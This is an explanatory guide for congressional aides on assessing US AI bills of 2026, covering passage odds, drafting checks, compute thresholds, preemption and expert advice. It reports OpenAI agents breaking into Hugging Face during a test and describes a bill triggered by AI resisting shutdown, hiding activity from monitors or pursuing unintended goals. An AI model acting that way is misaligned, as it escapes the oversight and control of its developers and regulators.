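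A bill's chances also depend on whether the president will sign it. President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry and prefers that companies police themselves, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026). From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them. In the 118th Congress, President Biden vetoed 13 measures and Congress overrode none.

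Cost estimates are easy to misread. The Congressional Budget Office, Congress's nonpartisan budget agency, must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. An estimate therefore usually confirms that a committee has approved the bill, which the aide could learn from the bill's history, and a missing estimate means little before that approval. A low estimate also doesn't mean a bill is cheap for everyone, because the headline number covers the federal budget. A rule that cost AI developers billions could cost the government very little.

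### Travelling inside another bill

For many proposals, the best route is a must-pass bill, one that Congress can hardly avoid passing. The usual examples are government funding bills and the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy. Sponsors try to attach their proposals to these bills because leaders will have to find floor time and votes for the larger bill anyway.

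*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) describes the versions of the fiscal 2027 NDAA that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved by October 2026. In November a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia drew new attention to sales of AI chips to China. Lawmakers circulated language from several export-control bills to add to the NDAA, and both House leaders, Johnson and Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions, according to Lau and colleagues. An aide then had good reason to read those bills closely, even if none had moved far on its own, because their subject belonged in the NDAA and their language could pass as part of it, with both leaders' backing.

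Sponsors of many other bills can also claim that theirs might go into the NDAA, so an aide should ask whether anyone negotiating the final text has agreed to include the bill. Passage of the NDAA itself isn't guaranteed either. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes disputes over the defence budget and military action against Iran that left the fiscal 2027 act's future uncertain in November. Senator Tim Kaine, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, expected Congress to settle the act together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. That would tie the act to another hard negotiation, with a government shutdown possible on December 11.

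### Two bills from the summer of 2026

Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on June 25. Four weeks later he joined Lieu in introducing the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
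|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Moran (R-Texas) | Lieu (D-Calif.) and Moran |
| House committee | Energy and Commerce | Homeland Security |
| Who must comply | Developers that the Commerce Department designates by regulation | Companies offering others a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop and earned them at least $500 million the year before |
| Main duty | Report dangerous behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security breaches | Keep the ability to restrict or shut down the system, and report incidents |
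| Deadline for reports | 7 days | 15 days |
| Emergency power | None | Homeland Security may order a slowdown or shutdown |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |

Besides accidents, Moran's reporting bill would require a developer to report that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or that it had sped up AI research without being asked to. The developer would also have to report near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm. In return, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in most legal proceedings, and governments could not use the information to regulate the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders and six committee chairs about each report, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent.

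In October, Irwin called this the only bill so far that would have forced OpenAI to be open about the Hugging Face attack. That is plausible if Commerce had already designated the model. OpenAI might have argued that the attack fell under an exception for behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, but the bill's separate duty to report dangerous hacking capabilities has no such exception. The reports would be confidential, so the public might still not have heard about the attack.

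The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act after an AI system resisted a shutdown, hid what it was doing from a monitoring system or pursued a goal that its developer did not intend. The secretary could also act if unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. A company could ask for reconsideration of an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The company could later go to a federal appeals court.

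*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) presents the act as a response to the Hugging Face breach. But the act's definition of an incident excludes structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Whether the act would have covered the breach depends partly on whether an agent that escapes from a test counts as still being tested.

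The signs for Moran's reporting bill were weak. Irwin reports that he sits on the Ways and Means, Ethics and China select committees. None of them can send either bill to the floor. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* record from July shows no co-sponsors and no action beyond referral to committee. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* lists a Senate bill on tracking AI incidents, which was in the Commerce Committee that summer. An aide would have to compare the two texts before calling the Senate bill a companion, because bills with similar aims may impose quite different duties.

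The Kill Switch Act looked better because it had a sponsor from each party. But the groups endorsing it in Lieu's announcement were AI safety advocates, and none was an AI company. On November 26 the act was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and a Republican chair had little partisan reason to give a legislative success to a Democrat who had just won a leadership post. Neither bill was among the proposals that Lau and colleagues named for the NDAA, all of which dealt with chip exports. Neither bill authorises money for the department that would have to run the new system, though Congress could provide it separately.

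The sponsors still seem to have wanted their bills to become law. Lieu said in August that Congress should pass the Kill Switch Act that year, and in November that "it can be done in a lame duck session", meaning the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Sponsors often say such things, so the bills' texts are better evidence. Moran's protections for companies that report would make his bill easier for industry to accept. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials would have to consider graduated responses and the burden on small businesses, and would forgive minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days. A sponsor who wanted only headlines would have little reason to include these concessions.

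Even so, both bills were very unlikely to become law before January 3, 2027, when all pending bills expire and sponsors have to reintroduce them. The election changes the prospects of any new versions. Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls, while Moran will be in the minority and will probably need a Democrat to lead a reporting bill with him. He may already have found Democratic partners. Irwin reports that Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer floated a bill that combines parts of Moran's two acts, and that Moran was considering it. In November, Moran, Beyer and George Whitesides became co-chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write and advance AI bills.

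### What a bill can do without passing

If Congress passes a reporting duty in 2027, Moran's 2026 bill will have been useful even though it died in committee. A failed bill gives later drafters definitions to work from and critics time to find mistakes. It also shows which members might support a later version and what they would want changed. The American Leadership in AI Act draws on more than 20 earlier proposals in this way.

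A messaging bill can serve some of the same purposes, though its sponsor may care more about changing what Congress discusses. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and halt the development of advanced systems until the department was fully staffed and had safety rules in place. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill had almost no chance of passing in 2026, with Trump in office and both versions in Republican-controlled committees. But it gave supporters of a pause a specific proposal to defend. After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original backers, urged Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda. Depending on the office, the bill may also make a reporting requirement look moderate by comparison or make members wary of any AI regulation.

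Advising a member on whether to co-sponsor such a bill is therefore different from reviewing one that is about to reach markup. The member needs to know what position the bill commits them to, who else has signed and how an opponent could describe it in a campaign. The details of enforcement can usually wait. The aide should still note any useful text and check the bill again after a major incident or a change of majority, since either can give an old proposal a chance of becoming law within weeks.

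## Reading a technical bill for drafting faults

When a bill has a real chance of reaching a markup, an aide has to read the text closely enough to tell the member what it would do. Summaries and press releases are poor substitutes, because sponsors write them to win support, while agencies and courts apply the text. The aide also looks for drafting faults, mistakes that stop a bill from doing what its sponsor wants. Aides can find many of these without technical training if they know where to look.

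### Eleven checks

Definitions come first because a mistake in one affects every clause that uses the term. The quoted clauses are fictional unless the text names a bill.

1. *Definitions and scope.* If "artificial intelligence" means "software that makes predictions from data", the bill covers spam filters and weather forecasts. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses a narrower term, "foundation model". To count, a model must have broad training data, a design meant for general output and the ability to adapt to many kinds of task. An aide can test a definition by reading each duty with the full definition in place of the term.

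2. *Who must comply.* A duty on "major AI companies" lets every company argue that it is not major. A sound clause gives a test that a company can apply from its own accounts, such as "a developer that received more than $500,000,000 in revenue in the preceding calendar year". Small words matter here, since two tests joined by "and" cover fewer companies than the same tests joined by "or".

3. *The duty.* Almost any company could claim to obey "A developer shall take appropriate steps to keep its models safe". A better clause is "Before releasing a covered model, a developer shall test whether it can help a user make a biological weapon, and shall send the results to the Secretary". It specifies an action, a time and a document that an inspector can ask for.

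4. *The enforcer.* "The Federal Government shall ensure compliance" gives the job to nobody in particular. "The Secretary of Commerce shall enforce this section and may require a developer to produce records" gives it to one official, with a power that official will need.

5. *Penalties.* "A fine of not more than $50,000" may cost a large developer less than complying would. It also leaves open whether a month of violations counts once or thirty times. "Not more than $1,000,000 for each day on which the violation continues" settles the second problem, but the aide still has to compare the total with the revenue of the companies the bill covers.

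6. *Deadlines.* Suppose a bill gives an agency 180 days to write testing rules and gives developers 90 days to comply with them. Developers would have to follow rules that did not yet exist. The compliance date should depend on the rules: "not later than 180 days after the Secretary publishes final regulations".

7. *Money and staff.* "The Secretary shall carry out this Act using existing funds" gives an agency new work and nobody to do it. A sound clause authorises a yearly sum and lets the agency pay enough to hire specialists. Even then, the agency gets no money until Congress provides it in a separate appropriations act.

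8. *Fit with existing law.* "Notwithstanding any other provision of law, a developer shall publish its training data" could override privacy and copyright law, perhaps by accident. The drafter can prevent this with an exception: "Nothing in this section requires a developer to publish personal information or copyrighted material."

9. *Preemption.* "No State may enforce any law relating to artificial intelligence" could remove state laws on subjects the bill never touches. A narrower clause displaces only what the bill replaces: "No State may require a developer to report an incident that this section requires the developer to report to the Secretary."

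10. *Updating technical terms.* A number written into a statute stays there until Congress changes it. A power to redefine terms "as the Secretary considers appropriate" goes too far the other way, because it lets an official rewrite the law. A workable compromise is "The Secretary shall review the threshold each year and may raise or lower it by regulation, after public comment, to cover the models that present catastrophic risk".

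11. *Feasibility.* "A developer shall ensure that no user can obtain harmful information from its model" demands a guarantee that no developer can give. "A developer shall test its safeguards against known methods of attack and correct the weaknesses it finds" asks for work that engineers know how to do. This is the check on which aides most often need outside help.

### Testing a compute threshold

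Many bills on frontier AI decide which models to cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text a model learns from, each a little shorter than a word on average. For each token, computers perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters.

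The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Here is how two invented models compare with that threshold:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 billion (6 × 10^11) | 250 billion (2.5 × 10^11) |
| Training tokens | 30 trillion (3 × 10^13) | 60 trillion (6 × 10^13) |
| Training compute | 1.08 × 10^26 | 0.90 × 10^26 |
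| Covered? | Yes | No |

Alder took only 20% more computing than Birch, so whether the bill covers each model depends on details it has to settle. Suppose Birch's developer then uses another 0.15 × 10^26 operations for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The total rises to 1.05 × 10^26. The bill now covers Birch if it counts later training as well as the first run, as the FRONTIER Act does, but not if it counts only the first run.

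The aide also has to know which parameters to count. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If Alder used 60 billion of its 600 billion, its training would have taken about 1.08 × 10^25 operations, roughly a tenth of the threshold. An aide who relied on the model's advertised size would wrongly conclude that it had crossed the threshold.

Even a perfect count of training compute would miss much of what makes a model dangerous. Better data and training methods can produce a stronger model with less compute. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one. Models can also perform better when they use more compute on each answer, which doesn't count as training.

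In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. Epoch AI estimated both figures because OpenAI does not publish them. If the estimates are right, a compute threshold set between the two figures would have covered GPT-4.5 but exempted GPT-5, the stronger model.

A compute threshold is still useful as a first filter. Developers can estimate their compute before training begins, and a small company can easily tell that the law does not apply to it. But the threshold needs regular review, and the agency should be able to raise or lower it. Cheaper computing may push many harmless models over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it, while more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

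### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), had 45 sections on subjects from school curricula to data centre cooling. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out the draft's rules for frontier models. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that these rules would not apply to most companies that only use AI.

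The draft's coverage test was clear but left a gap. The heaviest duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they did not cover well-funded labs that sold little. The main duty was drafted more carefully. A large developer had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including decisions about models it used only internally, and then comply with the plan. Without the compliance requirement, a company could have published a strict plan and ignored it.

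The audit rules were weaker. Each large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The auditor would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found it unclear what would happen if they were not. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but a developer that cooperated might not have to act on the auditor's findings. The draft also shielded auditors from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, which removed one reason for them to be careful and made the threat of losing their licence more important.

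The enforcement provisions were better. The federal and state attorneys general could both act against violations, with fines of up to $1 million a day. A year-long violation could cost up to $365 million, though a fixed fine matters much less to the largest developers. Developers had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

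The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) puts CAISI's current appropriation at $15 million. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported that the law would "allocate" $300 million, which overstates what an authorisation does. Representative Scott Franklin (R-Fla.), who supports the draft, was already seeking more money for CAISI through the separate appropriations process, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

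The whistleblower section protected employees who reported a violation of federal AI law, but Bullock notes that state laws, including California's, already do that. It did not protect someone who warned the government about a serious danger that broke no law. Because few federal laws govern how companies develop AI, many of the most important warnings could go unprotected.

Trahan's office said that Commerce could update key definitions, so the draft had a way to keep its technical terms current. Outside the frontier rules, though, one requirement would have been hard to meet. When AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the employer would have had to estimate the percentage of job losses caused by AI. A company that cut 200 jobs after its sales fell and it bought new AI tools would have no obvious way to calculate that percentage. It could more easily report which tasks the tools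 had taken over.

Despite these faults, Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He particularly valued Commerce's power to write detailed rules. California requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but it cannot require much detail in them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies by publishing a document that Bullock describes as barebones. Under the draft, Commerce could have set a minimum quality for these documents and detailed standards for auditors. Setting these standards would also have given the federal government experience it might need in a later emergency.

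In June, the government used export controls to suspend Anthropic's most advanced models, which strengthened this argument. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* cites the suspension as an example of the uncertainty that governments and developers face without a clear statute. But the benefits depend on who runs the system, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

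### The draft's preemption clause

In return for the new federal rules, states would have lost, for three years, the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft defined development broadly, to include setting a model's training objectives, training and fine-tuning it, and deciding before deployment whether it met safety thresholds.

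Supporters wanted one national standard. Representative Erin Houchin (R-Ind.) said that a patchwork of fifty state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, has argued more specifically that states could define AI products differently and that the cost of complying with all of them would burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

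Trahan's office read the clause fairly narrowly. Federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The clause would also displace a California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, and generally applicable laws, such as those on civil rights and privacy, would stay in force.

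Bullock doubted that courts would read the clause so narrowly. No existing federal preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can predict its effect with confidence. He placed it between "relating to", which can displace any state law with a connection to the subject, and "expressly regulates", which displaces only laws that regulate the subject on their face. He thought courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, so California tried to ban the sale of certain meat. The Court struck down the sales ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses.

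On that reading, a state law addressed to companies that deploy AI would still be preempted if those companies could comply only by changing how developers train it. Some state laws to protect children from chatbots might be preempted for this reason. Bullock also thought the clause would almost certainly displace provisions of a Texas law that forbids developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office had said that laws against such material would survive, but it was describing laws that apply generally, and Texas wrote this one for AI.

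Bullock worried most that the draft would preempt laws states had not yet written. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and he expected them to pass stronger ones from 2027 to 2029 as the risks became harder to deny. He concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, but he wanted Congress to pass a version with narrower preemption.

Many other critics also focused on preemption. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, opposed any limit on the states' power to regulate AI development, as MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy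 group, told Gizmodo that the draft gave up state protections "for nothing in return", which was unfair because the draft included audit and reporting rules. Public Citizen, a consumer group, made the better point that the draft did nothing about harms such as algorithmic discrimination or damage to young people's mental health, yet could stop states from addressing them through rules on development.

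### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

After receiving comments on the draft, the sponsors split it up and put the frontier safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Representative Scott Peters (D-Calif.) said that comments from researchers, experts and advocates had produced a better bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte).

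The new preemption clause is much closer to the sponsors' stated aim. It covers only transparency, audits and incident reporting, all of which the bill regulates, and it expressly preserves state laws that protect minors. The bill also lets Commerce order the suspension of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but it makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. An aide should tell the member about this limit, because it appears to rule out using export controls for the same purpose.

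The copy of the bill that Trahan's office posted, dated the day before its introduction, has broken cross-references. The definitions are numbered 1 to 22, but later sections refer to them by letter, so the power to raise the computing threshold refers to a "subsection (l)" that does not exist. The letters match the order of the definitions (*l* is the twelfth letter, and "frontier model" is the twelfth term), which suggests that someone renumbered the list and forgot to update the references. A court could probably work out the meaning, and legislative counsel could easily correct the references.

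The definition of "affiliate" could cause more trouble. The bill adds an affiliate's revenue and spending to the developer's own, so a rich company can't avoid the rules by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But the definition mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent company that owns the subsidiary directly. Adding "directly or" before those words, with a small change to the rest of the definition, would fix this.

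Under the new coverage test, a "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The revenue threshold is far lower than in the June draft, but a lab that has spent billions and sold nothing would still be exempt from the publishing and audit duties for large developers. Changing "and" to "or" would cover that lab, but it would also bring in developers with modest spending, so the sponsors might prefer to drop the revenue test.

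The bill's rule for updating thresholds contradicts its stated purpose. It requires Commerce to set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient training methods. Yet Commerce may only increase the thresholds. If a more efficient method made models below 10^26 operations dangerous, Commerce could not lower the threshold to cover them. The bill's deadlines could also conflict. Commerce has 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and developers that already qualify as large must publish theirs within a year of enactment. If Commerce ran more than six months late, these developers would have to publish before knowing the requirements.

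By mid-September the House Science Committee had approved eleven bills containing most of the original package, but none had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as referred to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees. Obernolte hoped it would get a hearing in November and that the House could vote on a combined bill in December.

On November 19, Trahan published a summary of proposed changes. They would let more protective state laws stand and allow federal officials to order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The second change would answer Bullock's criticism of the audit rules. The full text had not appeared by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and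 the current bill expires in January.

When the text does appear, an aide should look for a definition of "more protective". A state might require reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that kill someone, while the federal law allows 15 days but also covers near misses. Unless the bill has a rule for comparing the two, or names someone to do it, the courts will have to decide which law is more protective.

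### The Burr–Feinstein encryption draft

An older discussion draft had a fault that was much harder to repair. In early 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help it unlock an iPhone used by an attacker in San Bernardino, California. That April, Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, published the draft, called the Compliance with Court Orders Act. It would have required a company that received a court order for data to provide the data "in an intelligible format" or give whatever technical help was necessary to obtain it. The requirement would have covered makers of devices and software, communications services, and almost anyone else who helped people send or store data.

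The duty was clear, but some companies could not have obeyed it without redesigning their products. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the sender and the recipient hold the keys to a message, so the company that carries it cannot read it, even under a court order. To comply, the company would have had to build in a way to read messages, and security experts warned that criminals and foreign governments might exploit it. The draft would in effect have banned a kind of product, yet it also stated that it did not authorise the government to require or prohibit any specific design.

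The draft was also so broad that it could have covered small software projects whose developers had no means of handling court orders, and it specified no penalty for disobeying them. The White House declined to support it, Senator Ron Wyden promised to filibuster it, and its sponsors never introduced it.

Better wording could have fixed the bill's scope and penalty, but not its central problem. Burr and Feinstein wanted companies to be able to produce readable data in every case, which end-to-end encryption is designed to prevent. They could have exempted companies that did not hold the keys, which would have defeated much of the bill's purpose, or openly proposed to ban the technology. An engineer could have explained this choice to the senators' aides before anything was published.

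### The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

A bill can also pass because nobody in an office reads the relevant page in time. On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's main budget bill, which was more than 1,000 pages long. A provision on pages 278 and 279 would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Twelve days later, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote that she had not known about the provision and would have voted no if she had. If she had voted no and every other vote had stayed the same, the bill would have failed.

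The Energy and Commerce Committee had published the provision on May 11 and approved it that week, and the press had covered it. But Greene did not sit on that committee, and the budget bill combined the work of many committees on taxes, health care, immigration and other subjects. Party leaders released a package of late changes on the evening of May 21, and the House voted early the next morning after an overnight debate. Her staff may have spent those last hours on the changes rather than on text that had been public for ten days.

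A small office can't put every page of such a bill through eleven checks overnight, but its aides can search for the words most likely to signal a large change, such as "no State", "notwithstanding" and "repeal", and for subjects the member cares about. A search for "artificial intelligence" would have found the moratorium in seconds. The aides can also divide the bill by subject with other offices and ask committee staff what changed since the last version.

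The Senate had more time and removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 on July 1. The episode also helps explain why the Great American AI Act met with suspicion a year later. Obernolte had supported the moratorium, which, as Bullock notes, would have replaced the state laws with essentially nothing.

### Telling a fault from a disagreement

Greene objected to what the moratorium would do, and clearer wording would not have changed her mind. Aides need to distinguish this kind of objection from a drafting fault, which they can do by asking whether the sponsor would want to fix the problem. Obernolte and Trahan would presumably want to correct a reference to a nonexistent subsection, or a definition of "affiliate" that let a parent company escape. A member who believes that states should be free to regulate AI developers is objecting to the policy, because the sponsors understand the clause the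 same way and still want it.

Some objections are hard to classify as drafting or policy objections until the sponsors explain what they meant. If they intended the June draft to displace only state laws that its own rules would replace, "specifically regulating" was a drafting fault. If they wanted to displace more state laws, the phrase may have done what they intended, and critics disagreed with them about policy. Bullock suggested that the sponsors add a clarifying amendment if they had meant the narrower version. The FRONTIER Act's clause suggests that they were at least willing to accept that version.

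An aide who finds a drafting fault can send replacement wording to the sponsor's office, even if the member plans to vote no. A policy objection goes to the member, who can seek an amendment, ask for something in return or oppose the bill. Lobbyists often blur the two by calling a bill "unworkable" when they dislike its purpose. The aide can ask them for workable wording that would still achieve the sponsor's aim. If every version the lobbyist offers removes the duty the bill imposes, the complaint is probably about the policy.

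## Getting expert advice and allowing for its bias

Aides most often need outside help to judge whether anyone could do what a bill requires. The New Republic's *It’s Time to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad* describes a Congress overwhelmed with advice from think tanks, trade associations, lobbyists and executive agencies, without the capacity to work out which of it is true. Many of these advisers want the bill to pass, fail or change, and those with the most at stake often answer first.

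### Whom an aide can ask

The speeds below are rough, since a committee chair's office gets answers sooner than a new member's.

| Source | Usual speed | Depth | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee staff | Hours | Good on the committee's own subjects | Work for the chair or the senior minority member |
| Congressional Research Service (CRS) | Hours to weeks | Good summary of existing knowledge | None in the policy |
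| Science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Weeks for a short explainer, a year or more for a full study | High | None in the policy |
| Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | Days for informal advice, weeks for an estimate | High on costs, narrow elsewhere | None in the policy |
| Executive agencies | Days to weeks | High on how a law would work in practice | Their own powers and budget, and the president's position |
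| Hearings | Weeks to prepare | Usually shallow | Depends on the witness and on who chose them |
| Academics | Days for a call, years for new research | Very high on a narrow subject | Reputation, research funding, personal views |
| Think tanks | Hours to weeks | Varies widely | Ideology and funders |
| Companies and lobbyists | Often the same day | High, including unpublished facts | Direct |

The three support agencies, CRS, GAO and CBO, are the safest place to start. CRS answers any office in confidence, so an aide can ask a basic question without embarrassment. But its analysts mostly work from published material and do not recommend a policy. GAO, Congress's auditor, gives priority to studies that a law requires and to requests from committee leaders, so an aide to a junior member may need a committee to make the request. CBO also states in its formal estimates whether a bill's requirements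 would cost private companies more than a threshold in federal law.

An agency's technical assistance is often the best guide to whether officials could run a new programme, but the same officials may want the programme. If Commerce staff advise that the FRONTIER Act's oversight system needs more money, they are probably well informed, but their department would receive the money. They also work for the president, so they may not mention problems the White House would rather not discuss.

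Hearings are a poor way to learn a subject because each member usually gets about five minutes for questions. They are better for making a witness commit to an answer in public. An aide will learn more by phoning the witness beforehand.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own agency for technical questions, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to get an independent view. In 1963, Senator Edward Bartlett had complained that committees often relied for expert advice on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

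A study usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could also act for the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. A board of twelve lawmakers, six from each chamber and evenly divided between the parties, oversaw the agency and approved its work. Staff then gathered the evidence, and contractors and outside panels supplied specialist knowledge. The report explained what was known and what was still in dispute, and set out Congress's options without recommending one.

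In 1980, Congress was considering whether to make manufacturers put chemical markers in explosives so that police could trace a bomb. Manufacturers said the markers would be expensive and ineffective. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found that the markers could help police but raised real concerns about safety and cost, as The New Republic recounts. Congress decided against the requirement, as the industry had wanted, but it did not have to rely on the industry's claims. In 1983, OTA reported that polygraphs could detect stress but could not reliably tell whether lying had caused it. Congress temporarily blocked a Reagan administration plan to use polygraphs more widely on government employees.

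The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 items in 23 years, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. Congress capped the agency's permanent staff at 143 in its last decade, and its budget peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half the respondents called OTA's work very useful and none called it "not useful".

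Some critics of the Office of Technology Assessment thought its reports were biased or expensive, and others said it served only a narrow group in Congress. A 1984 paper from the office had angered the Pentagon because it cast doubt on whether space-based weapons could stop a Soviet missile attack. The most serious practical complaint was that a full study took too long for a committee that had to vote in a few weeks.

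The argument that prevailed was that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated other agencies' work. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, the Senate Republican Policy Committee said that CRS could probably take over many of OTA's duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. OTA disagreed in *The OTA Legacy*, which described CRS as a source of rapid information, GAO as mainly an evaluator of existing programmes, and OTA's own work as deeper and more technical. OTA had an interest in defending its work, but later events mostly support its account. Congress closed OTA in September 1995, and no other agency fully took over its work. GAO published its first technology assessments only after Congress told it to in 2002, and had completed 16 by 2019.

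In 2019 GAO brought this work together in a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. The team writes short explainers as well as long assessments like OTA's. It has no bipartisan board of lawmakers to choose its subjects and defend its findings, and it is part of an agency that mainly does audits. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full substitute for OTA.

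### Why Congress has not rebuilt it

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could revive the agency by giving it money and appointing a new board. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final spending act left it out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025).

The latest attempt is a bill that Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced on October 29, 2026, with three other Democrats and Obernolte. It would rename the agency the Congressional Office of Technology. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes how the sponsors tried to answer the old criticisms. Any member could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to respond within 14 days. The board would try to balance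 formal studies between the parties and publish a yearly count of requests from each. The office would coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplication. It could also borrow scientists and engineers from universities and companies for up to a year. These experts could bring current knowledge of AI, but they might also favor an employer they expected to rejoin, so the bill calls for measures against conflicts of interest.

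FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* notes that the bill does not specify any funding. The bill expires in January, and similar bills failed in three earlier Congresses.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to advise it, has drafted two smaller proposals. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make GAO's team permanent by law. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, which the National Academy of Public Administration proposed after Congress ordered a study in 2018. Strengthening GAO's team avoids the work of starting an agency, but it does not give members the two-week service in Takano's bill.

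Cost is a weak explanation for the delay. Transformer puts OTA's final budget at about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million, still a tiny share of the federal budget. The $6 million that supporters have requested is a small fraction of that, and an underfunded office might be as slow as critics said the old one was.

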